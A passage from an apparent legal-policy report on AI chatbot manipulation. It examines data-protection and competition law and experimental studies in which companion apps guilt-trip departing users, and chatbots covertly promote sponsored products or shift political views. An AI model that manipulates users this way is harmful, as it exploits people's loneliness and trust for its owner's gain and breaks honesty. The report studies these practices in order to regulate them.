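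The new investigation could come closer to addressing manipulation. Luka told the Garante that it improved its model using snippets of conversations and users' reactions, such as "love" or "meaningless". A model trained on such reactions may learn to say whatever makes people feel attached. Luka said it removed identifying details first and relied on its legitimate interests as the legal basis, but it did not explain in its assessment how it had weighed those interests against its users'. If the Garante rejected that basis, Luka would have to change how it trains the model, although the reason would still be its use of personal data, not the attachment the model may encourage.

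### The fine on OpenAI

The Garante's other major chatbot case also began with an emergency order, issued in March 2023 after a data breach at ChatGPT. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the charges concerned the failure to report the breach, the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks and an earlier information campaign that OpenAI had not carried out; none concerned manipulation.

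The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a financial guarantee, and annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. If a company has its only or main EU establishment in one country, that country's authority normally leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante formally charged the company.

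The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The court disagreed, following an EDPB opinion that a change of establishment matters until an authority adopts its final decision. The Garante should therefore have transferred the case to Ireland. The court did not examine the other grounds of appeal, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court never decided whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. When the court ruled, the Garante said it needed to see the reasoning before deciding whether to appeal. The reasoning became available in May.

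Luka had made a similar argument, claiming an establishment in the Netherlands, but the Garante found no evidence of one. An AI companion company with a genuine Irish subsidiary would normally answer to the Irish authority, however many of its users lived in Italy. Other authorities can still take temporary measures in urgent cases.

Those temporary measures have so far changed chatbots more than fines have. Cross-Border Data Forum describes the OpenAI fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch period of generative AI. It also notes that OpenAI introduced age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training within weeks of the 2023 emergency order. An authority investigating an AI companion company could use the same power to make it stop exploiting users' sensitive disclosures during the investigation.

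### Influence that needs no profile

Much manipulation works without a profile of the user. A companion chatbot can tell every departing user that it will be lonely, without using any information about them. It can also respond to what a user wrote a minute ago by saying, "You sound sad tonight. Are you sure you want to go?" The GDPR applies to that reply because the company has to process the user's message to produce it, but the company's contract with the user provides a legal basis for processing a message in order to answer it. If the message reveals nothing sensitive and the company keeps no record, most of the rules above do little to restrict the reply.

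The fairness principle might still apply. An authority could argue that a company uses a user's message unfairly if its chatbot analyses the message for signs of weakness and then tries to make the user feel guilty. This is a reasonable interpretation of the EDPB's guidance, but it would turn data protection law into a general ban on manipulative replies, which a court might well consider a matter for consumer law or the AI Act.

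A similar difficulty arises when the data was obtained lawfully. Suppose a user agrees, after a clear explanation, that her AI companion may remember everything she says and use it to make conversations more personal. When she wants to cancel, it reminds her that she has nobody else to talk to. The company can argue that this is the personal conversation she agreed to. The authority would have to answer that her consent did not cover using her isolation against her, or rely on the fairness principle instead.

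Some AI systems steer users without relying on their personal data. A shopping agent might always favour sellers who pay commission, whoever the customer is, and a political chatbot might give everyone the same slanted answers. If an authority ordered both companies to delete every profile they hold, neither product would become less biased.

### Pending changes to the GDPR

A proposal from the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, would amend the GDPR. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates it to 19 November 2025. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the proposal is not yet law.

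The European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data so that information would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition. A narrower one could have made it easier for companies offering AI companions to treat conversation snippets without names as outside the GDPR.

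The Council accepted a new provision, Article 88bis, on legitimate interests as a basis for using personal data in AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by a privacy campaign group, says the provision would make such use automatically lawful and calls this "digital expropriation". White describes it more neutrally as a clarification of the lawful basis that also requires appropriate safeguards. On noyb's reading, a company could analyse old conversations to improve its AI companion's appeals without having to justify how it balanced its interests against those of users. The rules on fairness, purpose and sensitive data would then matter more. The provision refers to the existing right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway.

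Sensitive data may lose some protection too. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council supports an exception for such data in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. The effect on manipulative companion apps depends on the final wording. A broad exception for operating AI might justify using a person's depression to keep her subscribed, while one limited to sensitive details that end up in training data by accident would not.

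The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating only once Parliament has a position. A June draft report by two parliamentary committees would largely preserve safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, paused the talks in Parliament.

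## Competition law: manipulation as an abuse of market power

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. It applies even if the company uses no personal data, so it could cover a shopping agent that favours the same sellers for every customer, a practice that data protection law barely restricts. But it binds only companies with great market power, and authorities have used it mainly to keep markets open to rivals. No authority appears to have treated an AI system's manipulation of its users as an abuse.

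### Market, dominance, abuse and justification

An authority first defines the market by asking which products customers would accept as substitutes. In the standard test, it asks whether a small but lasting price rise would drive away enough customers to be unprofitable. Many chatbots are free, so the authority may have to consider a drop in quality instead. If a free assistant began working advertisements into its answers and many users went back to an ordinary search engine, search engines would probably belong in the same market. This test works poorly for manipulation, because users who don't notice the advertisements have no reason to switch.

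The authority must then show that the company is dominant in that market, although dominance itself is lawful. The Court of Justice normally accepts a market share of 50% as enough to show dominance, but authorities also consider how easily customers can leave and new firms can enter.

A dominant company abuses its position if it exploits customers or if it excludes rivals by means other than offering a better or cheaper product. It exploits customers, for example, when it imposes terms they would refuse if they had an alternative. The company can justify its conduct only by proving that the conduct was objectively necessary, perhaps for security, or that its benefits to consumers outweigh the harm to competition.

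The authority does not have to prove intent to establish an abuse, but it can use intent as evidence. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Tomra* (2012), a case about machines that take back empty drinks containers. If engineers wrote in an internal message that they had tuned an assistant to keep shoppers from seeing cheaper rivals, the message would help to show the tuning's likely effect. To impose a fine, the European Commission must also show intent or negligence. The fine can be up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

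As for effects, an authority need only show that exclusionary conduct is capable of restricting competition. In *Servizio Elettrico Nazionale* (2022), the Court of Justice added that the authority need not prove direct harm to consumers, because damage to the competitive structure of the market is enough. The authority therefore does not have to find a user whose decision changed. But if an assistant manipulates a million users without weakening any rival, the authority has no exclusion case and must show exploitation.

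### Exploiting users who have no alternative

The best-known exploitation case on personal data began in Germany. In 2019 the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Facebook dominated the German market for private social networks. To open an account, users had to accept terms that let Facebook combine their activity on the network with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The authority prohibited Facebook from combining the data without voluntary consent, but imposed no fine.

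Meta, formerly Facebook, argued that a competition authority had no power to apply the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023). It held that a competition authority may examine whether a company's terms comply with the GDPR if it needs to in order to establish an abuse. The authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions about the same terms. A breach of the GDPR is important evidence of abuse but does not prove it.

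The Court also held that users of a dominant network can validly consent to the use of their data. But dominance is a reason to doubt that their consent was free, and the company has to prove that it was. Meta dropped its remaining appeal in Germany in 2024, which made the Bundeskartellamt's order final.

It is uncertain how far this approach extends beyond Germany. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal European Papers, notes that the case rested on German law but gives reason to think the European Commission could take the same approach. In *Case C-252/21 Meta Platforms V. Bundeskartellamt*, Brook and Eben criticise the Court for not using the case to clarify how EU competition law relates to national law. This matters in practice because member states may apply stricter rules than Article 102 to a single company's conduct.

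Facebook's users had to accept the terms or go without the network. That is closer to coercion than to manipulation, and the Bundeskartellamt did not have to show that anything had impaired their judgment. The European Commission dealt with conduct closer to manipulation in March 2024, when it fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music streaming apps from telling iPhone users, inside the app, about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Commission called these rules unfair trading conditions, partly because they kept users from making informed decisions about where to subscribe. Apple challenged the decision in court. A dominant company's AI assistant would leave its users equally uninformed if its answers concealed cheaper offers, although Apple concealed them through contracts with app developers.

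### Steering users away from rivals

Authorities have examined user behaviour in much more detail in exclusion cases. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own price comparison service in its search results. Google displayed that service at or near the top, while its algorithms pushed rival services down. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on the fourth page.

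The Commission relied on evidence that people rarely look past the first page of search results. On desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of clicks, and the first result on the second page about 1%. In an experiment, moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The result was equally relevant in both places, so the drop was due to its position.

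The Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024, but it did not rule that dominant companies may never favour their own products. It relied on particular circumstances, including that Google's traffic was important to comparison services, that users tend to concentrate on the first few results, and that rivals could not replace the traffic they lost.

The Android case concerned an even simpler weakness, people's tendency to keep what they already have. Google required phone manufacturers to pre-install its search app and its Chrome browser if they wanted its app store. Google argued that rivals could still reach users, who were free to download another app or change their settings. The EU's General Court rejected this argument, as the Court of Justice recounts in *Google and Alphabet v Commission* (2026). Users could easily download rival apps for free, but did not do so on enough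 devices to make a difference. They also rarely changed their browser's default search engine.

A comparison by the Commission shows how strong this tendency may be. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices with Google's apps pre-installed went through Google. On Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing, the figure was below 25%. The comparison is imperfect, because people who chose a Windows phone may already have preferred Microsoft's products.

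Google also argued that people used its products because they were better. The General Court found that Google had not produced enough evidence of this, and that users' ratings in the app store did not seem to show a clear advantage. Rivals' products could also meet users' needs, so even superior quality would not have been decisive. The court also rejected, for lack of proof, Google's justification that pre-installation paid for a free operating system.

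The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026 and confirmed a fine of about €4.1 billion. According to the Court's press release, *Google Android* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the General Court was entitled to find a "status quo bias" in favour of pre-installed apps. The Commission does not always have to prove what would have happened without the practice, or show that the practice could exclude a rival as efficient as Google.

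This is a more generous approach to bias than in *Compass Banca*, where the Court asked how a specific offer could affect a reasonably careful borrower. In the Android case, the Commission could rely on data about the whole market, and no one asked whether a careful user would have resisted. But neither Google case established that anybody was manipulated. A user who keeps the search app that came with their phone may be happy with it. The consumer organisation BEUC, which supported the Commission in the Android case, argued that Google's practices limited consumers' meaningful choice, which differs from saying that Google overcame their judgment.

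### An assistant that recommends its owner's products

Suppose a company that dominates online marketplaces adds an AI assistant to its shop. A customer asks which vacuum cleaner to buy, and the assistant recommends the company's own brand.

To show exclusion, an authority could follow *Google Shopping*. It would need evidence that other manufacturers depend on the assistant's recommendations, that customers usually accept them, and that the manufacturers could not replace the lost sales elsewhere. It could test the effect of position by having the assistant suggest the same products in a different order. A search page lists ten results, but an assistant may name only one product, so a manufacturer could lose more sales by being left out than by being ranked low in a search. The case would fail if few customers used the assistant and most still found the other brands by searching.

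How the assistant persuades the customer plays only a limited role in this analysis. If it plays up her worries about allergies, the authority could use this as evidence that the company was not competing on quality or price. But a plain list that always puts the owner's brand first may exclude rivals just as effectively. Even a highly manipulative message is not an abuse of this kind if it does not harm rivals.

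Exploitation fits the customer's complaint better, but would be harder to establish. The authority might call the hidden favouritism an unfair trading condition, as the Commission did with Apple's rules. The company would answer that it had imposed nothing, since the customer was free to ignore the recommendation or ask another assistant. That argument would be weaker if she relied on the assistant because it claimed to compare everything on the market. No EU court appears to have decided whether biased advice can be an unfair trading condition. If it can, an overpayment of €20 would not be too small to count, because Article 102 does not require serious harm to each customer.

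The exclusion theory is also weaker if the assistant's owner earns commissions but sells no products, because the owner does not compete with the sellers it disadvantages. Those sellers could still complain of discrimination if the owner is dominant.

Even a successful case may do little for the people who received the bad advice. After the *Google Shopping* decision, the comparison site Idealo sued Google for its losses, and in November 2025 a Berlin court awarded it about €465 million. Google said it would appeal. Shoppers can claim damages too, but they would have to prove that the abuse made them pay more.

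### WhatsApp and Meta AI

The main European competition cases on AI assistants concern Meta AI, which Meta added to WhatsApp in March 2025 without users asking for it. In July the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation because it suspected that Meta was "imposing" the assistant on users by building it into the search bar and displaying it prominently, instead of competing on merit.

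The Italian authority was also concerned that users might become "locked in" or functionally dependent on Meta AI. Critics also fear that users will become dependent on AI companions, but the authority had a different mechanism in mind. As the assistant learns more about a user, its answers become more useful, and she would lose more by switching to a rival. She might therefore stay even if the assistant never pressured her.

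In October 2025 Meta introduced new terms that excluded rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. The case then shifted towards rivals' access. *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a post by the competition law blogger escadas, reports that the Italian authority had considered two temporary measures. One would have suspended the new terms, and the other would have stopped Meta from giving its assistant even more presence in WhatsApp at competitors' expense. The second was more closely related to how Meta steers users. But on 24 December the Italian Competition Authority announced in *A576* (2025) that it had ordered Meta to suspend the terms.

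The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta readmitted the other assistants but charged them a fee, which the Commission provisionally regarded as equivalent to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It had imposed interim measures only once before under the current procedural regulation.

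The Commission can issue such an order if it finds only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It provisionally found that Meta had dominated consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* attributes that finding to WhatsApp's large user base, its network effects and the difficulty of switching. The Commission did not find that Meta AI dominated the market for assistants, where it wanted to act while smaller companies could still challenge the large ones.

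The apparent abuse was refusing access to infrastructure that Meta had built for others to use and had opened to them. This theory comes from a 2025 ruling about Google, which had kept an app for charging electric vehicles off Android Auto, its software for using phone apps in cars. Hogan Lovells' *AI agents under antitrust and consumer* observes that the theory fits the WhatsApp case easily because Meta had already let others in and had a competing product there. The theory would be harder to apply to a platform that had never admitted outside assistants.

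MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision rejected Meta's arguments about technical strain and other routes to users. The order can last up to three years while the investigation continues. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Ribera (2026), the Commission's head of competition policy, hopes to decide the main case before the three years are up.

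These cases may still reduce manipulation indirectly, because users who can easily switch assistants can leave one that treats them badly. But the order doesn't require Meta AI or any competing assistant to give impartial answers. Competition can even make manipulation worse if the assistant that keeps people talking longest earns the most. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller make a similar argument about markets in general in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), where they argue that if one firm declines to exploit a profitable weakness in its customers, another will.

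### The Digital Markets Act

Article 102 cases are slow. *Google Android* took eight years from decision to final judgment. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a regulation adopted in 2022, avoids much of the work because the Commission does not have to prove dominance. Instead, it designates a large company as a gatekeeper for particular services, such as its search engine or operating system, and fixed duties then apply to those services.

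A company normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion or has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The user figures must have held for three years. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that misses these thresholds. Companies can contest designation in court. In June 2026 the General Court ruled that Facebook Marketplace should not fall under the DMA, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The ruling was only a partial victory for Meta, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

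Several of the duties resemble the cases above. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data across its services without consent. It must let users change default settings easily, and it may not rank its own products above similar products from other companies. The DMA's definition of ranking covers virtual assistants and applies even if the service presents a single result, so it fits an assistant that names only one vacuum cleaner. The Commission would have to show that the assistant favoured its owner's product, but not that anyone bought it or that a rival lost sales.

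The DMA also contains a rule on manipulative design. A gatekeeper may not undermine the choices the DMA guarantees by presenting them in a biased way or by designing an interface that subverts users' autonomy. An assistant that tried to guilt-trip its user out of switching to another default assistant could breach this rule if its owner were a gatekeeper for the relevant service. The rule doesn't protect choices the DMA does not guarantee, such as which vacuum cleaner to buy or when to end a conversation. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its main duties under the DMA, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

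No AI assistant appears to have been designated under the DMA in its own right. The DMA's list of services includes "virtual assistants", but the definition requires them to provide access to other services or control connected devices. Hogan Lovells therefore thinks the definition excludes a chatbot that only converses, and finds it unclear whether it covers more autonomous agents. In its 2026 review of the DMA, the Commission said it would monitor whether AI services should be designated as virtual assistants or whether a new category should be added to the list.

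ChatGPT could instead qualify as a search engine, as it has under the DSA since its designation on 31 August 2026. It has more than enough users, but OpenAI launched its search function only in late 2024, so the three-year requirement may delay automatic designation. The Commission could still designate it earlier after an investigation.

An assistant can also come under the DMA because it is part of a service the Commission has already designated. Hogan Lovells describes measures for Android that would give competing assistants the same integration with Google's apps as Google's own assistant, Gemini, has. With a user's consent, competing assistants could look up her photos or schedule events in her calendar. The measures would make it easier to replace Gemini, but they would also give competing assistants more of the personal information that makes tailored manipulation possible.

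### American monopoly law and dark patterns

Section 2 of the US Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation. The plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it through exclusionary conduct rather than by offering a better product. American law has no general equivalent of the EU's ban on exploitation. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that merely charging monopoly prices is lawful. A monopolist that uses its assistant to extract more money from its existing customers therefore does not breach section 2 unless it also harms competition.

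American courts take users' inertia into account. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. About half of US searches went through access points covered by those contracts. The 2025 remedy also bars exclusive deals for distributing the Gemini app, because the judge did not want Google to repeat the strategy with AI. Google has appealed.

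In *Are Dark Patterns Anticompetitive?* (2020), the legal scholars Gregory Day and Abbey Stemler argue that antitrust law should treat online manipulation as a way of competing unfairly. Courts have generally regarded persuasion as part of competition, since companies are supposed to try to win customers over. Day and Stemler respond that online manipulation erodes people's ability to choose rationally, so a platform can extract attention, data and money, and build up market power, without offering a better product. In their view, the harm includes what users give up even when the service is free.

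The argument fits some AI products well. If an AI companion pleads with users until they stay, its provider collects more conversations to train it on, and a competitor with a better product gets fewer chances to attract those users. American courts have also accepted that deception can be exclusionary. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court held Microsoft liable for deceiving software developers into writing Windows-only programs that they believed would also run on other systems.

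But Microsoft's deception directly weakened a technology that threatened its monopoly. When a company only misleads consumers, several federal appeals courts presume that the effect on competition is slight, because rivals can answer false advertising with advertising of their own. This presumption makes less sense for a chatbot's private messages, which rivals never see and so can't answer. The plaintiff would still have to show that the manipulation affected the market, not just the people who were manipulated.

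Other critics doubt that dark patterns need new legal theories. In *Designing a Pattern, Darkly* (2020), Justin Hurwitz argues that regulators should be careful about treating influence as wrongdoing, especially as the FTC can already pursue deceptive and unfair practices. He reasons that every design influences behaviour and that good design is hard. Antitrust would be poorly suited to borderline cases, because successful private plaintiffs receive three times their losses, and a company facing that risk might drop useful reminders and recommendations along with the manipulative ones.

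Another limit of competition law is that businesses without monopoly power use dark patterns too. Guerra, in *Redesigning Protection for Consumer Autonomy*, cites a study for the European Commission in which 97% of the 75 most popular websites and apps among EU consumers used at least one dark pattern. These businesses cannot all have been monopolies. Day and Stemler's theory explains how manipulation might entrench a powerful platform, but it would leave the same tactic lawful when other businesses use it.

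Courts may find that even the largest companies lack market power. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held a monopoly in personal social networking, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. The FTC appealed. By similar reasoning, an AI companion company could say that it competes with games, social networks and video services, which people also use to pass the evening when they are lonely.

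### Korea's ranking cases

South Korea's competition statute prohibits any company, dominant or not, from luring away competitors' customers by deceiving them, for example by making them believe that its products are considerably better than they really are or than its rivals' products. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has applied this rule to search rankings.

In October 2020 the KFTC fined the search company Naver about 26.7 billion won over its shopping and video services. It found that Naver had repeatedly adjusted its shopping algorithm in favour of sellers on its own marketplace. For shopping, the KFTC alleged both abuse of dominance and customer deception. It reasoned that customers were deceived because they expected the results to reflect relevance and did not know about the adjustments.

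The case against the online retailer Coupang, announced in June 2024, relied on deception, with no finding that Coupang was dominant. According to the KFTC, Coupang placed tens of thousands of its own products at the top of its rankings regardless of their performance, and had more than 2,000 employees write over 70,000 reviews of its own-brand goods. The final fine was about 162.8 billion won. Coupang argued that retailers everywhere choose which products to display prominently.

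That defence is somewhat convincing, since shoppers know that a supermarket decides which products go at eye level. It is less convincing when a shop presents its list as a ranking based on sales and reviews. Both companies challenged the KFTC's decisions in court, so the decisions show how the authority interpreted the rule, but not how much of that interpretation the courts will accept.

The rule would suit an assistant that claims to recommend the best vacuum cleaner while favouring its owner's brand. The KFTC would have to show that customers were likely to misunderstand the recommendation and therefore buy from the owner, but it would not have to define a market in which the owner was dominant. In this respect the rule is closer to consumer protection than to Article 102, although it also protects the competitors who lose customers. It is less useful against a companion chatbot that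 keeps a user from leaving by making true statements about her loneliness, because those statements do not mislead her about how good the product is.

### Companies too small to be dominant

Most AI companion apps are outside Article 102, the DMA and section 2 because they lack market power. An app with a million users can plead with every one of them to stay without significantly disadvantaging any competitor. A large company is not automatically covered either, because it may be dominant in messaging but have many rivals in companion apps.

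A user's lawyer might argue that the market is much narrower than it looks. Another app may be no substitute for someone who has talked to the same character for two years, which would give the company considerable power over her. American law has a partial precedent in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992). The Supreme Court accepted that a company without power in the market for photocopiers might still have power over customers who had already bought one and needed repairs.

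The analogy with Kodak would probably fail. Kodak was accused of shutting out independent repair firms, whereas a companion app that holds on to its users may not shut out any particular firm. An authority would also ask whether the company could profitably treat its attached users worse without putting off new ones, who can still choose among many apps. If the authority accepted that emotional attachment to a single product creates a separate market, almost any small company with devoted customers could be considered dominant.

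Competition law is poorly suited to political influence for a different reason. A dominant assistant may shift its users' views on immigration without excluding a competitor or imposing an unfair price or trading condition. Competition authorities could preserve people's access to assistants with different biases, but they could not order the dominant one to be impartial merely because it had changed how its users vote.

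## How to prove that an AI system changed a decision, and that anyone meant it to

A user who stays with an AI companion after it pleads with her not to leave can't be sure whether she would have stayed anyway. Yet most of the laws compared here require proof that an AI system changed a decision, or was likely to. Some also depend on what the company intended, knew or should have foreseen. Experiments can provide much of the evidence about decisions, but most of the evidence about intent is in the company's own files.

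### Staying after a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by measuring how often companion apps try to keep users from leaving. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used a manipulative tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 31% on Replika and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies.

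An authority could use such an audit to show that a product pleads with its users, and the result for Flourish to show that a companion doesn't have to. To measure the effect on people, the researchers recruited 1,161 US adults, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study. When they said goodbye, the companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell, 98 seconds if the companion said there was one more thing it wanted to tell them, and 42 seconds if it said that it existed only for them and begged them not to go.

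Because users were randomly assigned different replies, the replies must have caused the differences. This is good evidence that the tactics are likely to affect an average user, which is roughly what an authority needs for an order under the UCPD. But the experiment measured extra time and messages, not purchases or cancellations. Its legal value therefore depends on whether staying in a conversation counts as a transactional decision, which is currently uncertain but would be clearer under the proposed DFA.

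The company would also point out that most people were still trying to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75.4% of users said again that they wanted to go, and many were just being polite. The authority could answer that enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, so the company can't claim that the replies only made the conversation more pleasant.

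In a further experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. This gives a company accused of using pleas to keep subscribers a better defence, because it could argue that pleas drive them away. To settle the point, an authority would need cancellation figures for real subscribers, which only the company has.

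### Steering a purchase

The evidence on shopping assistants concerns a decision that consumer law clearly covers. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 US ebook readers in January and February 2026 to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly designated a random fifth of the options as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the others.

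| How people shopped | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

The most useful comparison for a court is between 26.8% and 61.2%, because the two groups used the same interface and differed only in the instruction to persuade. A company therefore couldn't attribute the change to the convenience of chatting. Only 22.3% of people in the 61.2% group noticed any bias.

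A hidden commission counts as a misleading omission only if the omission is likely to affect the consumer's decision. In this experiment, disclosure labels lowered the share of participants choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, so the company could argue that its silence made no difference. An authority might do better to challenge the persuasion itself as undue influence or a breach of professional diligence, although it would then have to show more than a hidden commission.

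An investigator would also need to look at what the assistant wrote about the other products. According to Salvi and colleagues, the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to unsponsored books and describing them flatly. Outright false claims were rare. Checking only whether the recommended product performed as advertised would therefore miss most of the manipulation.

The experiment doesn't establish financial loss. When the researchers offered people a dollar instead of their chosen book, those the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the sponsorship, about five more in every hundred gave it up. These results support the claim that the assistant changed what people chose, but not that it left them worse off, let alone that it caused the significant harm the AI Act's ban requires.

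### Separating manipulation from good arguments

A changed decision doesn't prove manipulation, because honest persuasion changes decisions too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The researchers had instructed the system to explain what donations achieve, which is lawful persuasion if the facts are true. The experiment proves that the system changed how much people gave, but it is little evidence that the system bypassed their judgment.

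Their other experiments, on political opinions, make it harder to rely on users' own accounts. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that the AI had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A user may therefore testify sincerely that nothing misled her and still be wrong.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI system's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The effect on new donation decisions was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading may not matter for a purchase, since the buyer has already paid, but to prove that an AI system changed a vote, the evidence would have to show that the influence lasted until election day.

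Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative tactics more directly, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They also told one version to use tactics such as guilt and fear, and gave another only the goal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other, but both versions changed people's views by about the same amount. In the financial conversations, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing preferences.

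A company could use the policy result to argue that its chatbot's facts, not its appeals to fear, changed a user's mind. To answer that, an authority needs a comparison in which only the tactic differs. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another design, which plants dark patterns at set points in a conversation and asks for a decision immediately afterwards. This makes it easier to link a choice to a particular message than a survey at the end of the conversation would.

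Companies can also object to evidence from another country. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. American results may be a reasonable starting point for a case in Italy, but an Italian authority would be safer testing Italian users.

Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented investment funds and food supplements. An authority applying the AI Act's ban will therefore have to infer significant harm from smaller effects in experiments, reports of real cases or the company's long-term data.

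### An average effect and one person's decision

The evidence for covert political influence is weaker than short persuasion experiments might suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's chatbot argued against its users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot and then, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation.

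In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert effect ran from minus 1.6 to plus 3.7 points, so the effect on the vote could have been zero. A more detailed attitude scale did detect a small effect. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and even those who did moved far less than people in the open conversation.

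A company could cite this study against a claim that its chatbot had covertly changed users' political views. But the researchers had kept their instructions restrained, and a company willing to raise politics more often might have more influence. Its users would also be more likely to notice, since even the restrained chatbot seemed more biased to users than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to keep using it.

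These studies all report averages. That may be enough for an order to stop a practice, but someone claiming back her subscription fees has to show that the practice influenced her.

The book experiment shows how far an average can help. About 27 in 100 people chose a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot, and about 61 in 100 with the persuasive one. At most 27 of those 61 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, so persuasion must have changed the choices of at least 34 of the 61, or about 56%, leaving sampling error aside. An American civil court, which normally asks whether a fact is more likely than not, might give that figure some weight. But the figure is the same for every buyer who chose a sponsored book, including those the chatbot did not influence.

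This reasoning hardly helps an individual when the effect is small. If 50 in 100 users would have supported a policy anyway and covert persuasion raises the number to 51, the figures show influence on only one of the 51, and nobody can tell which. Across a large electorate, a shift of one percentage point may still decide a close vote. Rules on systemic risk can address that possibility, but a voter's own lawsuit probably can't.

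An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. Suppose 2% of a companion's users are recently bereaved, and its plea changes the decisions of half of them but has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is one percentage point, which is too small for many experiments to detect. An authority could find the stronger effect by examining bereaved users separately, but only if it suspected that they were susceptible and could identify them in the company's data.

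An individual claimant needs evidence about her own behaviour. Her case is fairly strong if the records show that she opened the cancellation page, received a message about her late husband and closed the page a minute later. It is stronger if she had already found another app and told a friend she was leaving. The company might reply that she stayed because it offered her a discount that evening. Evidence from experiments could then help a court decide which explanation is more plausible.

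### What benchmarks can add

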